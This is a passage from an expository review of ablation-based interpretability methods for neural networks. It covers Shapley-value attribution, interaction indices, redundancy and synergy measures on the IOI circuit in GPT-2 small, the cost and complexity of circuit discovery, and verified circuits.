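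The Shapley value is considered fair because it meets four conditions, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) list in their survey, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*. The values must sum to the score of the full set (efficiency). Two components that would add the same amount to any set of the others must get equal values (symmetry). A component that never changes the score must get zero (the null player condition). If the score is the sum of two other scores, such as those on two prompts, a component's value must be the sum of its values for each (linearity). Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that meets all four.

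The interactions I(T) defined earlier give a short proof. The joint effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of I(T) over every T contained in that set. If a model has only one nonzero interaction I(T), the members of T are interchangeable, so they must get equal values, and every component outside T must get zero. Since the values must sum to I(T), each member gets I(T) divided by the number of members. The effects in any other model are sums of such terms, so by linearity each component's value is the sum of its shares of those terms.

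A component's Shapley value is therefore its single effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. In the war-years task, for example, MLP1 and MLP2 each get half of their interaction of +0.216. If these two are the only players and the rest of the model is left intact, their Shapley values are 0.482 and 0.625, which sum to the joint effect of 1.107. The mean of a component's noising and denoising scores is also a Shapley value, in a game whose two players are the component and everything that bypasses it. The study of temporal preferences that ranked attention layers by this mean was in effect ranking them by their Shapley values in this game.

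### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, consider this infeasible for more than 15 to 20 units. Shilov and colleagues measured all 64 subsets of the six vowel neurons in Llama, which would be enough for an exact calculation, but the IOI circuit alone has 67 million subsets.

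Most studies instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders. The experimenter starts with the intact model, ablates the components one after another in the order drawn, and credits each with the drop it causes. Each order needs n ablation runs and gives one sample for every component. Averaging these samples gives an unbiased estimate, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

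Choosing the orders more carefully can help. One technique in the survey by Rozemberczki and colleagues pairs each random order with its reverse. In the example above, whichever of A and B gets 2 points in one order gets 0 in the reverse, so a single pair of orders gives the exact values. One pair is enough whenever no interaction involves more than two components.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) added two shortcuts for image classifiers, whose components are filters that each respond to a visual pattern. The first is to stop early. Once enough filters are removed, the network no longer works, so removing more hardly changes its accuracy. When accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops removing filters in that order and gives the remaining ones zero credit for it. This makes the computation almost ten times faster.

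The second shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to learn which of several slot machines pays best without wasting too many plays on the others. Finding the 100 most important filters doesn't require precise values for the rest. The algorithm therefore keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues to sample only the filters whose interval includes the current 100th-largest value, since the others are already clearly in or out of the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, most needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with around 100,000 for plain sampling, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from plain sampling.

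### From brain lesions to language models

Neuroscientists faced the problem of redundancy long before researchers began ablating attention heads. In a lesion study, researchers damage part of a nervous system and infer its function from what the animal can no longer do. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple neuronal systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed lesioning many combinations of parts and using the results to calculate each part's Shapley value. They called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), and tried it on a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey and on experiments that cooled regions of cats' brains to switch them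 off temporarily.

Experiments on animals rarely cover more than a few of the combinations. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a study in which biologists had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in a worm with a laser and measured how well it moved towards various chemicals. The study had tested 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs. A statistical model trained on those 31 predicted the rest. Its predictions explained 65% to 80% of the variance on experiments it wasn't trained on, depending on the chemical. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because averaging cancels errors if the predictor is unbiased.

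Ablations are much easier to run in artificial networks. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing the top filters by Shapley value also impaired recognition of particular classes, such as zebras, more than removing the top filters by single ablation.

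They also trained a second classifier with dropout, which encourages redundancy. Its filters had Shapley values closer to zero, as expected if more filters share the credit for each job. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still destroyed its performance, so even with dropout the network depended on a small group of filters.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Mixtral-8x7B, a large language model. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight experts, 256 in all, and sends each token to two of its eight. Estimating the experts' values from 1,000 random orders took just under nine days on one GPU. If the algorithm evaluated every step of every order, it made 256,000 runs at about three seconds each.

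They tested the ranking on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, more than a quarter of the total, lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so those experts are not dispensable as a group. Removing the 40 highest-ranked reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking is clearly informative, because removing the smaller set did far more damage. But accuracy can't fall below zero, so the result doesn't show that all 40 were needed.

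Because the Shapley value is linear, the same ablation runs can also give a component a separate value for each output token, logit or pixel. Dixit and colleagues call the resulting map of a component's contributions a Shapley mode.

### Three players inside one head

With few enough players, nobody needs to sample. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide the contribution of a single attention head among its three inputs. The head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it could attend to, and the match between query and key sets the attention weight. The third input, the value vector, is the content that the head copies from a position. (It has nothing to do with the Shapley value.)

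Each of the three inputs can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight combinations to measure. The query's Shapley value is a weighted average of what the clean query adds under each of the four combinations of key and value vectors. The weight is one third when both vectors are corrupted, one third when both are clean, and one sixth in each of the two cases where only one is clean.

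The score here measures how far the head's own output points in the direction that separates the two answers, such as "Mary" and "John". It is not the model's final logit difference. In GPT-2 small, the query gets the largest share of the credit in the name movers, and the key gets the largest share in the S-inhibition heads. The name mover result fits the account of the IOI circuit, where S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from "John".

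These shares still need careful reading because much of the query and key's effect may be an interaction between them, which the Shapley value splits equally. The two affect the attention weights only through their match. If a head produced its answer only when both were clean, each would get half the credit, as in the AND model.

### Equal shares from different mechanisms

In the OR, AND and sum models, every component has a Shapley value of one half. This is the component's single effect plus half of the interaction, which gives 0 plus half of +1 for OR, 1 plus half of −1 for AND, and one half plus 0 for the sum. The Shapley value therefore gives credit to the components that noising misses in the OR model and denoising misses in the AND model. It also credits all four components when a behaviour needs either both A and B or both C and D, giving each a quarter.

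But an equal share doesn't show how the components combine. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that separate values can't reveal redundancy, and that their method shows what a component contributes but not how. Comparing the Shapley value with the single effect recovers some of this information, because the single effects differ between the three models. With more than two components, the difference between the Shapley value and the single effect shows only the net result of all the interactions a component takes part in. Separating those interactions requires scores for pairs and larger groups.

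A component's Shapley value can be zero even when the component affects the score. To illustrate how their formula accounts for interactions, Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent and do harm when only one is present. Suppose the score is 1 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. The full pair then scores the same as the empty set, so the two Shapley values must sum to zero, and by symmetry each is zero. The null player condition guarantees that neurons with no effect also get zero, so the Shapley value can't distinguish them from this pair.

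A component's Shapley value also depends on how many copies it has. If any one of ten components can do a job worth 10 points, each gets a value of 1, the same as a component with no copies that adds 1 point. Someone who prunes a network by removing its lowest-valued components could delete all ten and lose all 10 points. This may explain part of the 14-point loss in Mixtral.

### What a negative value means

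A negative value means that a component lowers the score on average, across all the sets it could join. Removing it sometimes helps. In a network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces, and accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. One pair of neurons in the worm had a negative value for movement towards chemicals, but Kaufman and colleagues point to later experiments in which this pair helped the worm avoid toxic chemicals.

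In other cases, removing a component with a negative value changes nothing. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a small network that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. One of its output nodes stood for "no action". An input connection excited this node, and a loop from the node to itself limited its activity. Removing the loop alone made the network do nothing too often, and its score collapsed. Removing the input alone did no harm, and removing both restored the score.

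If a working network scores 1 and a frozen one 0, and these two connections are the only players, the loop's Shapley value is +½ and the input's is −½. The input's negative value comes entirely from the case where the loop is missing, which never occurs in the intact network. Single lesions gave the input almost no importance, so the Shapley analysis did find something they had missed. But cutting the input because its value is negative would not improve the intact network.

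Averaging Shapley values over prompts can hide large effects of opposite sign. Ancona and colleagues found units with large positive values on some inputs and large negative values on others. Such a unit's average can be close to zero or negative, so pruning by the average removes units that help on some inputs. The researchers got better results by ranking units on the mean plus twice the standard deviation, which protects a unit unless it is fairly consistently harmful across inputs.

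### The weight on damaged models

When components are removed in a random order, each is equally likely to take any position. With 256 experts, only one sample in 256 measures an expert's effect in the intact model, and half measure it in a model that has already lost at least 128 experts. Nobody uses such models in practice, and an expert's effect there may have little to do with its normal role.

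One reply is that heavily damaged models often have little effect on the Shapley values in practice. Early truncation works because a classifier that has lost enough filters has almost no accuracy left, so removing more filters barely changes it. Nearly all of the credit therefore comes from accuracy drops before the collapse, and the values mostly reflect moderately damaged networks.

This reply assumes that the score has a lower bound, but the logit difference has none. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit get 5% of the credit, a Shapley value of 0.18. This value is the average of their effect with the circuit intact (+1.44) and their effect with it removed (−1.08). The average is small because these two substantial effects mostly cancel, and only the first occurs in normal use.

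Single ablation measures each component's effect only in the intact model, and it satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player condition. The Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, which means that the components' shares sum to the total, but it has to use damaged models to do so. Whether efficiency is worth having depends on the purpose. For example, someone who wants to know what one head does in the running model doesn't need shares that add up.

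### Should a backup get equal credit?

A name mover and a perfect backup each get half the credit, although the backup writes nothing to the intact model's output. Real backups are less extreme. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the interaction between the three name movers and the eight backups was +0.72. If the two groups are the players and all other heads stay intact, the name movers get 0.64 and the backups 0.66, or 0.21 per name mover and 0.08 per backup. More than half of each group's credit comes from the interaction, which appears only when both groups are removed.

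This division suits someone who wants to delete a behaviour, because the backups must be deleted too. Ancona and colleagues similarly defend equal credit for symmetric units because there is no reason to prune one before the other. Their example is a tiny network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Two of its units are each active on half of the inputs, a third is active on all of them, and a fourth has no influence on the output. Their Shapley values for squared error are 6.25, 6.25, 37.5 and 0, respectively. Gradient scores are zero even for the useful units, because the trained network makes no errors and its loss therefore has zero slope.

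But these two symmetric units contribute equally in the intact network, unlike a name mover and its backup. A mechanistic account is usually meant to explain how the model produced its answer, and on that view the backup deserves no credit for the intact model's answer. Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that the Shapley value does not reveal mechanisms. They use it as a guide to which parts to study, and they found the cause of the frozen network by recording the activity of its nodes.

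The objection is to the value function. As with the two rocks and the bottle, v depends only on whether the output survives each combination of removals, not on which component produced it. Any rule that uses v alone and respects symmetry must give two interchangeable components equal credit. An experimenter who wants to credit the component that produced the output can change the game by holding the backup's output at its level in the intact model, so that the backup can't respond when the name mover is removed. The name mover then gets all the credit. Both divisions satisfy the same four conditions, so the conditions don't determine which one to use.

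## How are interactions among pairs and larger groups scored?

A component's Shapley value includes an equal share of every interaction the component takes part in, but doesn't show which interactions these are. Interaction indices assign a separate number to each pair of components, and can do the same for larger groups. The indices covered here all derive from one exact decomposition of the score, but differ in how they handle the terms for larger groups, which are usually too numerous to report.

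### An exact decomposition

The Möbius transform gives each set S of components the part of its score that smaller sets don't account for:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Summing m(T) over every subset T of S gives v(S), so the decomposition loses no information. Game theorists call the m(T) terms Harsanyi dividends, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses both that name and "Möbius coefficients". The interactions I(T) in the earlier sections are the same transform applied to ablation damage, e, instead of the score, v.

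Suppose that A and B are two name movers, either of which is enough, and that C is a head whose output determines which name they copy. The score is 6 if C is intact along with at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. Each component scores 0 alone, so the single terms are zero. The pair terms are m(A,C) = 6, m(B,C) = 6 and m(A,B) = 0. These add up to 12, but the full set scores only 6, so m(A,B,C) = −6.

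The redundancy of A and B shows up only in the triple term, because neither does anything while C is ablated and their pair term is therefore zero. Decomposing the ablation damage e gives different terms for the same model. Ablating C alone causes damage of 6, as does ablating A and B together, and a triple term of −6 corrects for the overlap. All other terms are zero. Both decompositions are exact, but v measures the effect of restoring components to the fully ablated model, while e measures the effect of ablating them from the intact one, where A and B can replace each other and their redundancy appears in the pair term.

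A set of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. *TN-SHAP-G* shortens the list by adding together each component's terms of the same set size. For C, the totals are 0 for the single term, 12 for the pairs and −6 for the triple. Dividing each total by its set size and adding the results gives C's Shapley value, 0 + 12/2 − 6/3 = 4.

### What happens to the larger terms

An index that stops at pairs needs a rule for the terms of three or more components. The rules are easiest to compare through the interaction of a pair in a particular context T, where T is the set of other components left intact:

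Δ(T) = v(T, A, B) − v(T, A) − v(T, B) + v(T)

Δ for A and B is how much A's contribution changes when B is added. In the example, it is 0 when C is ablated and −6 when C is intact. The Möbius term uses only the empty context, while *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) writes the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices as weighted sums over all contexts.

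The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one component, puts it in a random order with the others, and averages Δ over the sets that come before it. It also equals A's Shapley value when B is always intact minus its value when B is always ablated. In the example, these values are 0 and 3, so the index is −3. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), Grabisch and Roubens proved that this is the only index meeting a set of conditions that includes this equality. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context equal weight.

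*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index with a chosen maximum size. The index reports every Möbius term below that size unchanged and divides each larger term equally among its subsets of the maximum size. With a maximum size of two, Faith-Shap instead chooses the single and pair terms whose sums best approximate v over all subsets. *Learning to Understand* (2024) describes this as a projection onto functions with no terms above the maximum size, with the Shapley kernel weighting each subset's error.

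The next table shows how much of a larger term each pair inside it receives when the index stops at pairs.

| Index | Share of a three-component term | Share of a four-component term |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 3/10 |

In the name-mover example, these rules give the following values:

| Index | A | B | C | A,B | A,C | B,C | A,B,C | Total |
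|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius transform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 | not reported | 9 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3 | 3 | 3 | not reported | 10.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 | not reported | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 3 | not reported | 6 |

All four indices show the overlap between A and B, which the pair's Möbius term does not. Three of them give the same value for every pair, but only because each pair has just one other component as its context.

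The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices don't add up to the full score of 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed their index to fix this. In one of their examples, three components add 1 point each and a further c points when all three are present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair c/3, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, a total of 1.5c. Subtracting half of each pair's index from its members' Shapley values restores the right total, but it leaves each component with a single effect of 1 − c/6. This is negative when c is above 6, although no component does any harm. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give the figure as 1 − c/3, which doesn't restore the total.)

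Their other example is a majority vote, where the score is 1 if at least two of three components are intact. The Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair because Δ is +1 when the third component is ablated and −1 when it is intact, and the two cancel. They consider this a flaw. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 because it puts two thirds of its weight on the case where the third component is ablated.

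This preference for nearly empty contexts is a drawback in patching experiments, where the intact model is usually the one of interest. Computing the index on ablation damage instead of the score gives more weight to contexts where most components are intact, which can change the conclusion. A positive value on the score means that two components need each other, while a positive value on damage means that they can replace each other. For the majority vote, the index is +1/3 on both, because two components need each other when the rest are ablated and can replace each other when the rest are intact. For pairs, switching from score to damage changes only the sign of the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices.

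### Two meanings of "synergy" and "redundancy"

The change of sign between score and damage causes confusion mainly because researchers name arrangements by sign, so the same arrangement can have different names.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call training images synergistic when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and redundant when they are worth less. Their method, which they also apply to attention heads, finds Fourier coefficients that can be converted into any of these indices. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) ablated attention heads and a group of influential MLP neurons in six medical language models, first separately and then together. They call the effect synergy when the joint damage exceeds the sum of the damage from each ablation alone, and redundancy when it is less than that sum.

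| Joint damage | Interaction in damage | Interaction in the score | Simplest case | Butler and colleagues | Shreyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than the sum | Positive | Negative | OR: either is enough | Redundant | Synergy |
| Less than the sum | Negative | Positive | AND: both are needed | Synergistic | Redundancy |

The largest interaction Shreyas and colleagues found was in AlphaMed-8B. Ablating the heads had an effect of 5.557 and ablating the neurons 2.071, which add up to 7.628. Ablating both had an effect of only 5.822, so the interaction was −1.806, which they describe as pronounced redundancy between the heads and the neurons. But if the two groups could replace each other, ablating both would do more damage than the sum. Once the heads are gone, ablating the neurons adds only 0.265, which suggests that the neurons act mostly through or together with the heads.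 The measurements weren't repeated, and Shreyas and colleagues don't interpret the smaller interactions in the other five models.

The studies of sycophantic heads and particle jets discussed earlier also use "redundancy" when ablating two components together does less damage than the sum of their separate ablations. The term makes some sense because the damage from the two ablations overlaps, but it leads readers to expect that one component backs up the other when there is evidence against that.

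The meaning of an interaction's sign also depends on the signs of the single effects. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most influential pairs of features were substitutes. When the predicted price was below average, the single effects were negative and the pair interactions were positive, because two features that each lower the price together lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

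### Three-way parity

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that one signed number per pair can't describe how components cooperate. Their proof uses three random bits and a model that outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. They calculate v(S) by keeping the bits in S, replacing the others with random bits, and averaging the output. Replacing even one bit makes the parity equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v is ½ unless all three bits are kept, when it is 0 or 1. All the single and pair terms are therefore zero, and the triple term is +½ or −½.

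The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of the triple term, or ±¼. According to the theorem, the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices are also zero for every pair, but this is true only if they include triples. If they stop at pairs, then by the shares above each pair gets ±1/6 from Shapley-Taylor and ±¼ from Faith-Shap.

When these two indices are zero for the pairs, they are ±½ for the triple, so the interaction is still recorded. The theorem shows that pair scores can't represent an interaction among three components, not that signed numbers fail in general. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) gives a formula for recovering all of v from the Shapley interaction indices of all subsets. Aghilar and colleagues say their theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and they limit it to models with large terms but no small ones.

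They also tested the prediction on trained networks by dividing the combined size of their own measures by the size of each pair index. For the Shapley interaction index, this ratio was 411, but the theorem implies it should be 2, because their measure is ½ and the index is ±¼. The gap probably arises because positive and negative index values cancel when averaged over inputs. They calculated the index on the model's output but their own measure on its loss. The loss falls by ½ whenever all three bits are kept, whatever the parity, so an index calculated on the loss reduction would be +¼ for every input and would not cancel.

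### Smallest, standalone and largest gain

As an alternative, Aghilar and colleagues record how much a component's contribution varies. The gain of a component in a context is the drop in loss when it is added to the components already there. They take three gains for each component: the smallest over all contexts (U), the gain with no other component present (π), and the largest over all contexts. From these they define

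uniqueness U = smallest gain

redundancy R = π − smallest gain

synergy S = largest gain − π

so that U + R + S is the largest gain. (The names come from partial information decomposition, which divides information instead of gains.) The profile separates the three toy models that the Shapley value could not:

| Model | Smallest gain | Standalone gain | Largest gain | U, R, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
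| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 |

Each bit in the parity example has the profile 0, 0, ½. Two components that are worth ½ only when both are present would each have the same profile, so the profile doesn't show how many components an interaction involves. It can also miss redundancy. In the name-mover example, A, B and C each gain 0 alone and at most 6, so all three have the profile 0, 0, 6, as they would if the model needed all three. The profile shows no redundancy for A and B because neither has a standalone gain to lose.

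Aghilar and colleagues therefore also score pairs. A pair's synergy is the largest positive value of Δ in any context, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative value. A and B have a redundancy of 6 and a synergy of 0. These scores would be swapped in a model that needs all three components.

On artificial data with eight features of known roles, the method's scores for uniqueness and pair synergy correlated strongly with the true roles (0.98 and 0.91). Its redundancy scores correlated much more weakly (0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs). This may be because the trained networks didn't use the redundant features in the way the data allowed, but the test still gives little reason to trust the redundancy scores.

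### Ten heads in the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues then tested ten heads from the IOI circuit, leaving the other 134 heads intact. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets of the ten, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They repeated this with five samples of prompts, in about 21 minutes on one CPU.

| Head | Group | Smallest gain | Standalone gain | Largest gain | R | S |
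|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
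| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

For six of the heads, even the smallest gain is positive, so on average each helped in all 512 of its contexts. Aghilar and colleagues emphasise heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, which they describe as nearly invisible to single patching. Restoring one of these heads alone does nothing useful, but each adds between 0.44 and 0.78 in its best context.

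"Single patching" here means restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, unlike in the usual experiments. The restored head has to recompute its output without the S-inhibition heads, so 9.9's low standalone gain shows that it depends on them. Ordinary denoising still ranked 9.9 first, because it inserts an output that already contains "Mary".

The pair scores agree with the IOI results described earlier. The four pairs that combine induction head 5.5 with an S-inhibition head have an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, as expected for heads that work in series. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5, which both signal that a name is repeated, have a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy.

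Pairs within a group are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads as mainly redundant, but in both groups the average synergy is higher than the average redundancy (0.272 against 0.165, and 0.200 against 0.039). When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy came out slightly higher in both groups. (Three of these 26 heads are not in the published circuit.)

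In the larger analysis, they also report strong redundancy between the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers. As in the earlier ablation results, the sign probably means that a negative name mover does less harm once an S-inhibition head is removed, not that either can perform the other's function.

### The price of using extremes

A Shapley value averages over all contexts, while the smallest and largest gains each come from a single context. That context may be a heavily damaged model that never occurs in use, and Aghilar and colleagues' tables don't show which context produced each extreme. Extremes are also sensitive to noise, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high and the smallest too low. If every loss is accurate to within ε, the smallest and largest gains are accurate to within 2ε, but R and S only to within 4ε.

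With more components, there are too many contexts to check them all. Each of 26 heads has 33.5 million, so an experimenter has to sample them. Missing the worst context makes uniqueness look too high, and missing the best one makes the largest gain look too low. The 26-head test probably missed the worst context for head 9.6. The test's contexts include all those of the ten-head test, so no head's smallest gain should be higher than before, yet that of 9.6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061. A difference in prompts could also explain the change.

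The profile also depends on which heads are studied. In a set of 26 heads, a head's standalone gain is measured with the 25 others ablated, compared with nine others in a set of ten. With the larger set, head 9.9's standalone gain fell from −0.05 to −0.53, and head 8.6's fell from 0.467 to 0.017.

For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues reduce sampling noise with what they call diamond sampling. They measure all four scores in Δ in the same context and with the same replacement values, so that shared errors cancel. This lowers the variance of Δ if scores that differ by one component vary together more closely than scores that differ by two, namely v(T) with v(T, A, B) and v(T, A) with v(T, B).

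The condition held for all 45 pairs of the ten IOI heads, and the variance was 108 to 9,807 times lower than with four separately drawn contexts. Separate contexts are a weak baseline, because Δ is defined within a single context and drawing four adds variation unrelated to the interaction. In the parity example, the condition failed and coupling the samples raised the variance by about 16%.

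## How many ablations are needed, and can the number be reduced?

Measuring every subset of ten heads in the IOI circuit took 1,024 ablation runs per sample of prompts, and each additional head doubles that number. Whole models have far more components, so even testing only pairs and triples requires many runs.

| Components | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit, 26 heads | 325 | 2,600 | 67 million |
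| GPT-2 small, 144 heads | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads | 523,776 | 178 million | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 MLP neurons | 105 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | over 10¹³⁸⁰⁰⁰ |

Butler and colleagues report that one ablation run of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored on 120 questions, takes about 1.7 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, ablating all pairs of heads would take ten days, all triples of heads nearly ten years, and all pairs of neurons more than 5,000 years. Researchers often study learned features instead of neurons, and there are usually even more of those.

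An experimenter who already knows one set to remove, such as the name movers, can use conditional co-ablation, which takes a number of runs proportional to the number of components. Without a known set, the experimenter has to assume something about the model to avoid testing every subset. For example, if the score is 1 for every subset of n components except one, for which it is 0, each run rules out only one candidate, so finding the exception by ablation alone can take all 2ⁿ runs.

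### How hard the search is in the worst case

An experimenter can also read the network's weights, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that this doesn't make the search easy enough for many questions about circuits. They study how the amount of computation grows with network size in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component and mostly ablating by setting activations to zero.

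A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no polynomial-time algorithm finds one in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These are some of the results for a single input or a given list of inputs:

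| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do some u neurons or fewer reproduce the model's output by themselves? | NP-complete |
| Does ablating some u neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can patching k neurons or fewer from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete |
| Do some k neurons or fewer include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every ablation of up to k neurons from a given set H? | coNP-complete |
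| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Polynomial |

The question about H tests for redundancy. It belongs to coNP, the counterpart of NP, because one damaging ablation is enough to prove that the answer is no. Proving that the answer is yes means ruling out every such ablation. The question about which neurons respond is easy because an algorithm can check each neuron separately.

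The search remains hard even when it is limited to small sets. Trying every set of u neurons takes about nᵘ steps, as with the pairs and triples above. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several of these search problems, including finding a sufficient circuit, are W[1]-hard in the size of the set, so under standard assumptions the exponent must grow with u for any algorithm. The search also remains hard in shallow networks.

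The redundancy test is an exception if H is small. An algorithm can try every subset of H, so the exponential part of the computation depends only on H, not on the size of the model.

For the first four questions, some kinds of approximation are also intractable. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible one, guarantee a set within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size, or find the right answer with high probability. The percentage result doesn't by itself rule out guaranteeing a set at most, say, twice the smallest size. Whether the redundancy question has a useful approximation is still open.

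Requiring a circuit to work on all possible inputs makes the problem even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that it fails on none of them. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it.

The last problem in the table is tractable because its requirement is much weaker. If we remove neurons in a fixed order until none is left, at least one removal must break a working circuit, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. A binary search finds such a removal in about log₂ n tests for n neurons, or ten tests for 1,024 neurons. The circuit just before that removal is called quasi-minimal. It needs the neuron about to be removed, but all its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, is well suited to this easier problem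 and unlikely to solve the harder ones.

These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to search, but they set no limit for a network of fixed size such as GPT-2 small. Training might produce networks that are much easier to search than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing searches often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, since a poor search method can also fail on an easy problem. NP-complete problems can also be manageable in practice, because they can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, and existing solvers handle many large instances of those. The worst-case hardness does carry over to neuron-level searches in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons.

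### Circuits with a proof

A circuit that matches the model on sampled inputs may fail on inputs very close to them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The method places the model and the circuit side by side as one larger network. The verifier must prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in the region.

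A second guarantee covers the values used for patching. The circuit must stay within the tolerance when the components outside it are patched with any set of activations they could have on an input in a region, not just with zero or an average.

The third kind of guarantee concerns size, and here interactions matter directly. In one of their examples, a network adds three components, ReLU(x), −ReLU(x) and x, where x lies between 0 and 1. (ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.)

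| Components removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | x |
| ReLU(x) | 0 |
| −ReLU(x) | 2x |
| x | 0 |
| ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) | x |

Removing any single component changes the output, so a search that removes one at a time keeps all three. Removing the first two together changes nothing because they cancel. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of minimality:

| Level | Guarantee | Tests needed for n components |
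|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | About log n |
| Locally minimal | Every component is indispensable on its own | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside this one works | About n, if the test is monotonic |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists anywhere in the model | Exponential in the worst case |

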